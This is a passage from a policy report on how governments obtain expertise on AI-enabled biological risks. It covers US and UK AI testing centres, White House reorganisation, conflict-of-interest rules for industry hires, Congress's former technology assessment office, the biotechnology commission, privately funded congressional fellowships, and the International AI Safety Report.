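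In 2016 an earlier council had a working group on biodefence, led by Christopher Chyba and Wanda Austin. Its letter to President Obama, PCAST (2016), warned that advances in biology would substantially change the threat and that the government had to change how it thought and organised. The White House (2016) announced the recommendations on November 15, a week after the election, when Obama had about two months left in office. A council like this can spend months on a hard question, but it can't give an adviser a same-day answer about two sick people in Cambodia.

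### Proposals for rebuilding

In September 2026 Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* offered a partial defence of the reorganisation. Administrations have always arranged this work differently, and a separate pandemic office had split pandemic planning from the rest of biodefence, so moving it into the NSC made some sense. But the Atlantic Council thought that the White House had too few people left. It proposed six steps:

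- put the national security adviser in charge of biodefence
- hire more NSC staff to work on it
- revise the national biodefence strategy, last updated in 2022
- have the Pentagon update its 2023 review of biological threats
- improve the FBI's ability to trace attacks to their source
- make biological threats a higher priority for the president and the intelligence agencies

Putting one person in charge would settle who sets biosecurity policy. Even before the cuts, CSIS's *Eight Commonsense Actions on Biosafety and Biosecurity* recommended that the White House clarify this. Marco Rubio, the national security adviser, could take responsibility for biodefence, but because he is also the secretary of state, he would depend heavily on a deputy with the time and staff to do the work.

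A working group's report, republished by The Republic of Agora (2026), proposes an NSC biopreparedness office that would have authority to coordinate agencies' budgets and a duty to give Congress a single investment plan. Without any say over money, a coordinator can only ask departments to cooperate.

Harvard's Belfer Center published the longest set of proposals in August. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers AI models, biological data, design tools and DNA screening, as well as detecting outbreaks, identifying attackers and recovering from an attack. The title refers to the idea that attackers have less reason to strike a country that can withstand an attack. The report has a chapter on monitoring systems that would run continuously instead of starting up in a crisis, and an appendix of legislative proposals.

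Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, Biden's former homeland security adviser, led the project, and Cameron and Jha contributed. Much of the White House's former expertise is therefore still available, but at universities and think tanks. The report is more than 200 pages long, and someone on the president's staff would have to reduce it to a few decisions and find out which the budget office and Congress would accept.

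Keeping such people through a change of president may be harder than hiring them. A scientist who worked in both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration told the Washington Post that every handover disrupts continuity, and that the latest one was especially disruptive for biosecurity. The 2022 law limits the pandemic office to 25 staff but sets no minimum, so an office of two is legal. Congress cannot make a president listen to the office, but it could set and fund a minimum number of staff.

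## Government AI testing centres and the hiring of experts from industry

An official who doubts what an AI company says about its model needs someone else to test the model. The United States and the United Kingdom each set up a government centre for this in November 2023, called the AI Safety Institute. Britain renamed its centre the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in keeping with President Trump's order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

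### From test results to advice

To test a model for biological dangers, a centre first needs access to it, ideally before release and with the safeguards switched off. Without safeguards, staff can measure what the model can do rather than how often it refuses. Biologists then set it tasks. Good tasks are ones where real attackers have got stuck. Much of the best information about that is secret, but staff with security clearances can use it to choose tasks without telling the company why a task matters.

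The centre then has to explain its results in terms a minister can act on. If a model scores 60% on a virology test, the number alone doesn't help a minister decide what to do. The centre might instead report that the model helps trained biologists through a step that used to delay them, that beginners still fail at it, that the developer could block such requests within a week, and that a similar open-source model will probably exist within a year. The minister can then see what there is to decide and roughly how soon.

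Few centres could do all this alone. In late 2024 the US institute began chairing a taskforce called TRAINS. According to GovTech, its members included the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's AI office, the federal cybersecurity agency and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests and jointly assess national security risks. In principle this suited biology, because it put people with access to secret intelligence and people with medical expertise in the same group.

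The Trump administration later ordered a separate classified testing process. The Brennan Center reports that the cybersecurity agency, the Treasury and the NSA are jointly responsible for setting it up. None of them specialises in biology, and the cybersecurity agency has lost a third of its staff.

A dispute in June 2026 showed why officials and companies should agree on tests in advance. On June 12 the government forced Anthropic to take down its Mythos model and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic objected that officials were reacting to a narrow way around the safeguards. Access returned on June 30. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, calls the episode a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went, without shared facts. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that set off the dispute. Axios' *Inside the White House's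 AI power center* (2026) reported that the testing centre's director was holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick travelled to promote access to American models. The centre could have supplied shared facts if everyone had already accepted its tests as authoritative.

### The US and UK centres compared

The budget figures below come from the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

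| | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Parent department | Commerce | Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Mandate | Develop standards and test models, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as priorities | Study and test for serious risks to security, including chemical and biological weapons |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with companies | Voluntary agreements with companies |
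| Annual budget | $10 million | About eight times as much, or roughly $80 million |
| Leadership and staff | An acting head who also runs the parent institute; several departures | More than 100 technical staff by 2025, some from leading AI companies |
| Route to decision-makers | The commerce secretary and, informally, a White House office | Ministers in its own department, and the prime minister's AI adviser |
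| Published results | Stopped by August 2026 | Research papers and reports on trends, including in biology |

The two centres have similar mandates, and neither started out with the power to make a company hand over a model. This is a weakness, because a centre that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to soften bad news. ABC News compares AI testing with American car safety, where the government crashes the cars itself, publishes the data and sets the standards.

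Money is the most obvious difference, but the British institute also has unusually direct access to the prime minister. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025, so someone who helps to run the tests can explain them to the prime minister. But the arrangement relies heavily on one person, and a prime minister who hears mainly from the institute may not hear from its critics.

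The American centre's route to senior policymakers has been changing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and a wish to have the centre's leaders closer to AI policymaking. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

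Closer contact with the White House could get the US centre's findings to the president's staff faster, and supporters think it might also bring more money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or play down findings to please the AI industry. This is the conflict between relevance and credibility that Cash and colleagues described. Publishing the results would reduce the problem, because anyone could then compare them with what the White House said. The centre has stopped publishing its results, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

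### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, became director of the US centre. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to the *Washington Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The *Post*'s anonymous sources said officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic.

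The Commerce Department gave a different account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the same Thursday that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose someone else. A department official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to "move in a different direction". A spokesman praised the scientific leadership of Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration.

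The two accounts disagree about who made the decision and whether Burns had really started. Both may be partly right, since people often spend their first week in a government job on onboarding. The official statements did not mention Anthropic, so the reported reason comes from unnamed sources, but it is plausible because the company and the administration were in a serious dispute. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Meanwhile, the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model.

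Fall resigned in July after three months (Axios, *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who directs the centre's parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became acting head (Mitchell, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*, 2026). The centre had three leaders in about three months, while the government was deciding what to do about Mythos. Companies and officials, who already had little trust in each other, had to keep getting to know a new person.

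### Knowledge and loyalty

Most of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that make them. They know how developers train the models, which test scores a developer can inflate and which questions a company would prefer not to answer. When Elizabeth Kelly stepped down as the US institute's first director in February 2025, she wrote that no other group in the government could match its technical skill, as Fortune (2025) reported. She was praising her own staff, but she was probably right. Many people with such skill come from industry, including the British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Leung, who had also worked at OpenAI.

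Governments still have reason to be careful when hiring from industry. A new director might own shares whose value depends heavily on a test result. Rival companies might not want to show an unreleased model to someone who worked for a competitor a month earlier and might go back. A former employee may also share the company's view of which dangers matter, without meaning to favour it. In biology, this could lead them to examine chatbots closely and pay much less attention to specialised design tools, which other organisations make.

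Conservatives were already suspicious of Anthropic's connections. Three days before Burns started, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, an adviser in the Biden White House, had used a little-known law to hire staff who went on to promote policies that Anthropic supported. He and the staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. Officials who have to defend a decision in public will want to know about such ties. The ties don't prove that anyone gave bad advice, and the staff may have supported those policies for their own reasons.

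The administration does not seem to object to industry experience, since Scott Kupor, one of the officials it put in charge of AI policy that autumn, is a Silicon Valley veteran. It apparently objected to Burns because he had worked at Anthropic in particular. A government in a dispute with a company can reasonably hesitate to let a recent employee of that company run the centre that tests its products, but officials could have considered this before hiring him. Removing him within days showed other researchers that they might leave a well-paid job and lose the new one almost immediately. Nimitz Tech's newsletter *Weekly 04-27-2026* (2026) linked the episode to the government's wider difficulty in recruiting technical people.

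### What conflict-of-interest rules can do

US law already bars federal employees from working on a specific matter that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. They can usually comply by selling the shares involved or staying out of the matter. Under ethics rules, new employees should also stay out of most matters involving a former employer for a year if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. Their agency can make an exception if it needs them enough.

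A rule that keeps new hires out of their former employer's business for a year is much easier to apply to an ordinary researcher, who can spend that year testing other companies' models, than to the head of a testing centre. There are only a handful of leading developers, so a director who has to stay out of one company's business cannot do a large part of the job. A director from Anthropic who had sold every share might still have had to leave decisions about Mythos to a deputy, in a year when it was the model that worried officials most.

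These rules cover money and recent employers but not loyalty, which would be hard to write a rule for. A centre can make loyalty matter less by hiring from several companies, having a second team repeat important tests and publishing its methods, so that no single employee's bias decides the result. It could also appoint a director from outside the industry and put former company researchers in technical posts. Fall's appointment roughly fitted that pattern, but he did not stay long enough to show whether it works.

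### The White House task force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's AI work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

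The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on October 15, 2026, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, ending in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had asked the President's science council for a report on three kinds of risk, including "biosecurity and dual-use applications". The council previously had no duty to study biosecurity, so this is an opportunity for biologists to be heard.

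It is less clear who will be listening. One observer quoted in Scientific American described the council's new members as "a handful of billionaires and tech executives" whose expertise was in AI, quantum technology and nuclear fusion. Every council since 2001 has had at least ten academic researchers, except the ones Trump appointed. The council can invite outside biologists to help, and whether it does will matter more than who its members are.

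Reporters also quickly questioned the task force's expertise. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, pointed out that the cybersecurity agency was missing from the project. None of the four leaders is known for work in biology. Clayton was previously a federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (NPR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Cairncross, who will help Clayton run a working group on the White House's accord with AI companies, is responsible for cybersecurity.

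*The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes a person who called Clayton "hyper-competent and a problem-solver with good instincts". His experience as a securities regulator also suits the administration's approach. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Kupor and other officials think outside audits and reports to company boards can restrain companies almost as well as regulation, because of the consequences under securities law. Clayton knows what makes a board take a report seriously, but he would still need a biologist to tell him whether the auditors had tested for the right things.

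The chair of a task force doesn't have to be an expert if the members can find one and ask good questions. But the early plans suggest that biology could get little attention. Kupor intended to start by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries, but not laboratories, hospitals or DNA sellers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is building a system for AI companies to report problems such as breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. These are mostly computer security terms, so a company that noticed a customer asking worrying questions about a biological virus might not realise that it should report this too.

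The task force also has to settle disagreements that experts cannot. According to Curi, Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent encourage some oversight, including voluntary reviews of new models, while Michael and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, worry about slowing developers down. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

### Biologists and weapons specialists inside the centres

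Several proposals would put more expertise inside the testing centres instead of at the top. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan told the US centre to test frontier models with agencies that understand chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also called for recruiting leading AI researchers, but not biologists. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government must start rebuilding its expertise now.

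Specialists in biology and weapons could correct AI researchers who treat a high test score as proof of danger or a low one as proof of safety. Fewer of these specialists have worked for AI companies, so hiring them could also reduce the loyalty problem, though it would not remove it. A few philanthropic funders support much of the biosecurity field, and some of these funders also have links to AI companies, so critics could make the same complaint about biologists that the Washington Examiner made about Matheny's hires.

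If each specialist cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and security, a team of ten would cost $3 million a year. That is 30% of the US centre's budget but only about 4% of the British institute's. Laboratory trials would cost extra. Borrowing people from the national laboratories or the National Institutes of Health would be cheaper, but their home agencies could recall them in an emergency, when the centre would need them most.

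Classified work requires security clearances, which can take months, and people who hold secrets can't explain all their reasons to outside scientists. A government testing centre would still have to publish enough for others to check its general conclusions. Otherwise, officials would have to trust it as they now have to trust AI companies.

### An AI threat fusion centre

A testing centre can find out what a model could help someone do, but it doesn't know who is trying to do it. Companies see what their users ask but often can't tell who they are. Intelligence agencies may know that an institute abroad has links to a weapons programme, but not that its staff have been asking a chatbot about viruses. A fusion centre is an office where people from different organisations combine such information. It could help estimate the number of attempted attacks, a term in the risk formula from Anterola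 and colleagues that tests of models cannot estimate.

Hersman proposed an AI threat fusion centre in July 2026. She argues that biology needs one more than cybersecurity does. Cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, and companies and agencies already have ways to share information about them. Known cases of biological misuse are rare, the relevant intelligence is highly sensitive, and there is no established channel between the AI industry and the government. She expects a confusing period as models approach AI companies' biological thresholds, and wants people to know one another and have a plan before then.

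Hersman cites similar suggestions from other organisations. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants the government to designate a single "federal fusion point" for information on AI risks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants agencies to share intelligence with developers, and the Center for a New American Security wants more information-sharing with the industry. Designating an existing office would be quicker and cheaper than building a new one. Michael's reporting system could be a start, but it would only carry reports from companies to the government, and Hersman also wants the government to tell companies what to look for.

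Earlier fusion centres have a discouraging record. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States set up dozens of them so that federal, state and local agencies could share information about terrorism. A Senate subcommittee found in 2012 that they had produced little useful intelligence on terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security could estimate only that it had spent between $289 million and $1.4 billion on them. A centre for AI could be much smaller and have a narrower task, but it would compete with the testing centres for the few people who understand both AI and biology.

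Privacy is probably the most serious objection, because companies would be passing on what customers had typed, and most people who ask about dangerous viruses are students, scientists or just curious. Congress or the courts would have to decide when an agency could see a conversation or learn a user's name. Companies might also hesitate to report an awkward finding to a government that had ordered one of them to withdraw its models in June. Legal protection for companies that report in good faith would help, and so would a rule that the centre passes on warnings but has no part in punishing anyone.

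## Expertise inside Congress: an assessment office, a commission and fellowships

The testing centres and the White House staff work for the president, so legislators who rely on them hear what the administration is willing to share. Members of Congress worried about this long before AI. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often took advice on a scientific programme from "the very scientists who will spend the money". Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

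Congress has since tried a permanent office to assess technologies and a temporary commission on biotechnology that included legislators. It has also accepted fellows, specialists who work in legislators' offices while someone else pays them.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give it early notice of the good and bad effects of new technologies. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service, describes a governing board of six senators and six representatives, with half the members from each party. The chair alternated between the two houses, and OTA's director attended without a vote. Committee chairs could request a study for themselves or on behalf of their senior minority member.

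For much of its existence the office was limited to 143 employees, so it relied heavily on outside specialists, who helped the staff and advisory panels define a question before the main work began. In 23 years the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

The assessment office's reports set out options without recommending one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasted this approach with that of the National Academies, which usually seek a consensus on what Congress should do. He wrote that legislators often prefer to see the pros and cons of each option and decide for themselves. Pielke would call this honest brokering. The approach also suited a board split evenly between the parties, since members who disagreed about a policy could still approve a fair description of it.

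The office applied this approach to biological weapons in its 1993 report *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Its best-known estimate was that an anthrax attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, depending on the weather. This range, with the reason for it, was more useful to legislators than a single frightening number because it showed how much the death toll depended on circumstances. A companion paper covered the technical hurdles a weapons programme would face and the signs that might reveal it. Both dealt mainly with governments, which were then the chief worry.

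### Why Congress closed the office

Even the office's supporters complained that it was slow. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University said that its full reports could take 18 months or more. A Congress lasts two years, so a study requested on the first day might arrive with only six months left. The delay would be worse in AI. An 18-month study begun in January 2024, when RAND published its exercise with chatbots, would have appeared after newer models had outscored most virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The office also gave briefings, testimony and short memoranda while its studies were under way, but critics judged it by its long reports.

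Some Republicans also thought the office was biased. The fiercest dispute concerned its study of President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused staff of disclosing sensitive information and trying to discredit the plan. The director asked three analysts to review the study. They advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence too. Rush Holt, a physicist who served in Congress, later said the office had simply concluded that the technology wouldn't work as claimed.

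Holt may well have been right about the physics, but the office also needed legitimacy, in Cash and colleagues' sense, and a review by people one side distrusted could not provide it. The same Heritage paper praised the office's quality controls and said it performed an important function, so not all of its critics opposed the idea of scientific advice.

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 and set out to shrink the government. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill that ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), said the office had done a good job but duplicated the work of others, such as the Congressional Research Service and GAO, Congress's auditor. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO consisted of "auditors and accountants, not scientists". Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving a smaller version of OTA, with 50 fewer jobs and about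 two-thirds of the budget, into the research service, but the final law did not include his plan. The office closed on September 29, 1995, according to its publication *The OTA Legacy*.

The office's balanced board gave it little protection. The House did not formally appoint its members to the board in the new Congress, which left the senators to oversee the closure. Peha argues that this was because a party long in the minority had little reason to feel that the office belonged to it. The office was also easy to cut because it cost about $21 million a year and had few constituents outside Washington.

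### What replaced it

GAO took over part of the work and published its first technology assessment in 2002, on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. It had completed 16 assessments by 2019, when it set up a science and technology team with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140. GAO's 2026 review of dangerous pathogen research shows that Congress can still get a careful account of what experts agree on. But assessing a technology that hardly exists yet requires different skills from auditing.

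Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could revive the office by funding it and appointing a board. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for the office, which would have paid for about 25 people at the old office's cost per position, adjusted for inflation. The final budget included no money for it. The House Science Committee discussed the alternatives that December at a hearing, *Experts Needed* (2019).

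When Congress asked the National Academy of Public Administration for advice, the academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a congressional science adviser with a small office. It did not evaluate reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, because Congress had already spent years building up GAO. Harvard's Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) still argues for a modern successor.

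Congress had also been shrinking the existing agencies, which weakens the argument that they could absorb the work. R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018), from a think tank that favours limited government, cites cuts since 1985 of 29% at the research service and 41% at GAO. House committees had lost half their staff. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* makes a similar point and attributes poorly informed hearings on technology to the lack of expertise.

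### A commission with legislators on it

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) through the defence law for 2022 to study how biotechnology would affect national defence. Congressional leaders from both parties and the heads of the two armed services committees choose the commissioners. Four of the 11 commissioners NSCEB lists are sitting legislators, two of them Republicans (Senator Todd Young and Representative Stephanie Bice) and two Democrats (Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Ro Khanna). The others include scientists, former officials and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

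A senator on the commission knows which committee would have to approve a proposal, who would object and which bill is likely to pass this year, whereas an outside expert might just recommend that "the government" coordinate biotechnology better. The commission's four legislators can also introduce proposals themselves. In April 2025, in the week the commission published its main report, they introduced a bill to create a national office for coordinating biotechnology (NSCEB, 2025).

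The commission has also published draft bills, not yet introduced, as starting points for legislators. A draft saves a busy office weeks of work, and writing it forces the commission to decide who would have to do what. In 2025 the commission's staff and commissioners held 312 meetings on Capitol Hill.

Their favourite route has been the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024) reports that proposals the commission made in May 2024 became law that December. The commission's final report came four months later. It took three years, although *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*, an encyclopedia article, notes that the law had set a two-year deadline.

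### What the commission said about AI and biology

The commission's January 2024 staff paper, which cited RAND to reassure readers about chatbots, was an early and fairly small part of its work on AI. Its next papers, listed in NSCEB's *Latest Work*, included two on the security of gene synthesis that spring and *Driving AIxBio Innovation Through Data and Standardization* in June.

The April 2025 report made 49 recommendations. The commission was mainly concerned that the United States could lose its lead in biotechnology to China, and it wanted the government to invest at least $15 billion over five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*. It also recommended a network of remotely operated "cloud" laboratories. Later bills based on the report would set standards to make biological data ready for AI and give researchers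 a single place to find data that the government holds or funds.

These ideas could speed up medicine and farming, but they also affect security. Better data would improve biological design tools, including for someone who meant harm, and a remote laboratory could do work that a customer lacked the skill to do. The commission gave these risks some attention, and it counts the Cotton–Klobuchar bill on screening DNA orders among those that reflect its recommendations. But Congress had asked it about defence and competition, so a legislator who relied on the commission alone would hear much more about falling behind than about accidents or attacks.

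The agenda has some industry support. In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs endorsed five of the bills, including the one on DNA screening, as NSCEB (2026) announced. Four of the five are mainly about data or helping the industry grow.

### How much became law

According to NSCEB (2026), 26 provisions reflecting 25 of the commission's 49 recommendations had become law by August 1, 2026. Another 15 recommendations had received some bipartisan action in one house. The White House had acted on nine, some of which may overlap with those in law.

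Few advisory bodies can report a figure close to this, but the commission did the counting itself and included recommendations that Congress adopted only "in part". A law that orders a study could count for as much as one that creates an agency. In the summer of 2026, mandatory DNA screening and the national coordination office, one of the commission's central recommendations, were still only proposals.

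The total has also grown unevenly, from 21 provisions at the end of 2025, after that year's defence law, to 25 by April and 26 by August. Both armed services committees put more biotechnology measures into their defence bills that summer. The commission highlighted some of them, including prize competitions, a review of whether military specifications put biological products at a disadvantage, and a briefing on shelf-stable blood. None of these would help Congress judge whether an AI model makes an attack more likely.

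It is hard to know how many of the provisions Congress would have passed without the commission, because concern about China was already strong in both parties. But *Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA*, from INSS at the Pentagon's National Defense University, treats the 2026 law's biotechnology measures as a response to the kind of urgency the commission had expressed. Congress also passed the commission's early proposals quickly, which suggests that the commissioners influenced at least the wording and timing.

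### Fellows in congressional offices

Unlike a commission, a fellow can tell a representative what to ask at a hearing the next morning. An outside organisation usually selects specialists, trains them in how Congress works, helps them find an office that wants them and pays them for a year or two. The office gives them the same sort of work as its other staff, such as drafting questions, meeting lobbyists and commenting on bills.

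The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run a fellowship programme in Congress since 1973. Most of the fellows have doctorates, and scientific and engineering societies sponsor many of them. TechCongress, which began in 2016, places technologists there, such as computer scientists and engineers.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, runs the fellowship most relevant to AI and biosecurity. Most of its early fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. It places fellows in federal agencies and think tanks as well as Congress. Horizon does not require policy experience, and *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a notice for applicants, says it values attitude, abilities and knowledge more than formal credentials. Applicants can show their expertise through "deep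 self-study" as well as research or work.

Looser entry requirements bring in capable people whom a stricter fellowship programme would miss. But a fellow who has studied AI policy closely may never have worked in a laboratory, and colleagues who know even less may treat that person as the expert on viruses too. An office should therefore ask what its fellow knows, and the fellow should say when a question needs a virologist.

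Fellows also learn things that outside experts rarely do, such as how a senator decides which fights to take on. Many take this knowledge into their later work. Founders Pledge's charity recommendation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme by then had stayed in policy or public service. That is encouraging for those who want more people to understand both experts and policymakers, though applicants probably wanted such careers already.

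### The dispute over Horizon's funders

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon) reported that Horizon was paying the salaries of fellows in important Senate offices, and that fellows were already taking part in negotiations over AI legislation, in passages that the online news programme TYT (2023) read out. Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

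Open Philanthropy was well known for its concern that AI or engineered pathogens could cause a global catastrophe. Besides objecting to the money, critics feared that fellows would push this concern to the top of the agenda, ahead of problems such as biased algorithms, privacy and lost jobs. They also thought that rules designed around catastrophic risks could help the large AI companies, some of which had ties to the same network. Open Philanthropy, for example, had been an early backer of OpenAI.

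The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later made the same argument from the right. It stressed Horizon's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into reducing catastrophic risks. It reported that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and that Good Ventures, also funded by Moskovitz, gave $11.8 million in 2023. The 2023 amount is nearly twice what the House had voted to spend on reviving OTA, although Horizon also funds fellows outside Congress.

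Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that the fellowship did not exist to pursue particular policies. They said Horizon did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks or send fellows to particular offices.

A congressional office chooses its own fellow and can ignore the fellow's advice, and without fellows it might rely more on company lobbyists. But a funder can have influence without giving instructions. By paying for specialists in AI and biotechnology, Open Philanthropy made offices more likely to have someone to work on the subjects it cared about. Fellows who hope for a think tank job afterwards may also know that the same funder supports many think tanks. None of this shows that a fellow changed a particular bill, which would be hard to establish without the drafts and emails.

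There is no sign that either house changed its rules on privately funded fellows in response. Horizon kept growing, and in July 2026 it was recruiting for the following year, still offered places in Congress, and had more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

Congress could reduce the conflicts of interest that outside funding creates without losing the fellows' expertise. Offices could publish who pays each fellow and what the fellow works on. Fellows could stay out of decisions that directly affect their funders' investments or grants. Programmes could also seek money from funders who disagree with one another, although a cause such as preventing pandemics may not attract many donors with opposing views. Congress would solve the problem most completely by paying the salaries itself, but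 members would then have to defend spending more on their own staff.

### Comparing the three

| | Assessment office | Biotechnology commission | Fellowships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often 18 months or more for a full report, less for a briefing | Three years for the main report; seven months from some early proposals to law | Often the same day |
| Independence | No outside funder, but Congress controlled the budget | Independent of the president; legislators help write the advice and then promote it | Independent of Congress's budget, but private funders often pay |
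| Political context | Supplied by the board; reports left the choice to members | Very strong, since four commissioners can introduce bills | Strong, but limited to one office or committee |
| Change of majority | Lost its funding within a year of one | Worked under both parties, but expires by law | Programmes continue; individual fellows may lose their office |

Suppose a senator hears on Monday that a new AI model helps beginners grow cells, and has to vote on Thursday on an amendment about testing such models. Only the fellow can help in time. The fellow can find the study, ask its authors how large an effect they could have missed, and explain what the answer means for the amendment. But one person's quick work, perhaps paid for by a funder with views on the subject, is a poor basis for a law that will last ten years. For such a law, the senator would want something like an OTA report,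 in which staff overseen by both parties lay out the options and their drawbacks.

The commission is better at getting a proposal passed than at deciding whether it is a good one. Its legislators both write the proposals and promote them, so they have little reason to dwell on the case for doing nothing. The Congressional Research Service provides a partial check. In its summary of the commission's report, it suggests that members of Congress first examine whether action is warranted at all.

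Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections, which will test how well these arrangements last. AIBS's *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026), from a biologists' association, says the results reshaped the outlook for science. The commission's authority expires on December 31, so it won't be able to adapt to the results. It has been asking each of its supporters to choose one thing to do in 2027, and a Washington technology venue held a discussion, DC Tech Events' *After NSCEB* (2026), on November 17.

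Bills that haven't passed will lapse a few days later. Young and Padilla were both elected to six-year terms in 2022, so they can reintroduce theirs in the new Congress, but they will have to do so without the commission's staff, who knew the drafts best.

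## International scientific reports and panels written for governments

Few governments could staff a testing centre like Britain's or a biotechnology commission like the one in Washington. Since 2023, many governments have tried to share the work by asking scientists from different countries to summarise what is known about AI. The team behind the International AI Safety Report and a United Nations panel now report to governments in this way. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed four years ago to develop a similar group to advise them, but it still does not exist.

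### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, in November 2023. Stephen Clare, one of the report's lead writers, recalled that officials had many questions about AI and that there was little consensus on "the actual technical realities" (Xu, 2026, *Experts examine AI's potential risks*). The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

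More than 30 writers drafted the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) under Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist at the Université de Montréal. Specialists in each subject checked early drafts. A full draft then went to senior academic advisers, companies, non-profits and an Expert Advisory Panel, to which 29 governments, the European Union, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member. According to the report, the panel gave "technical feedback only", and the writers decided which comments to accept.

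Governments have much more control over the best-known model for such work, the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes how governments edit the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, while scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. A government that has approved every line cannot easily disown the summary. But the IPCC has completed only six full assessments in 37 years, while Bengio's team published two editions about a year apart, with two interim updates because AI was changing quickly.

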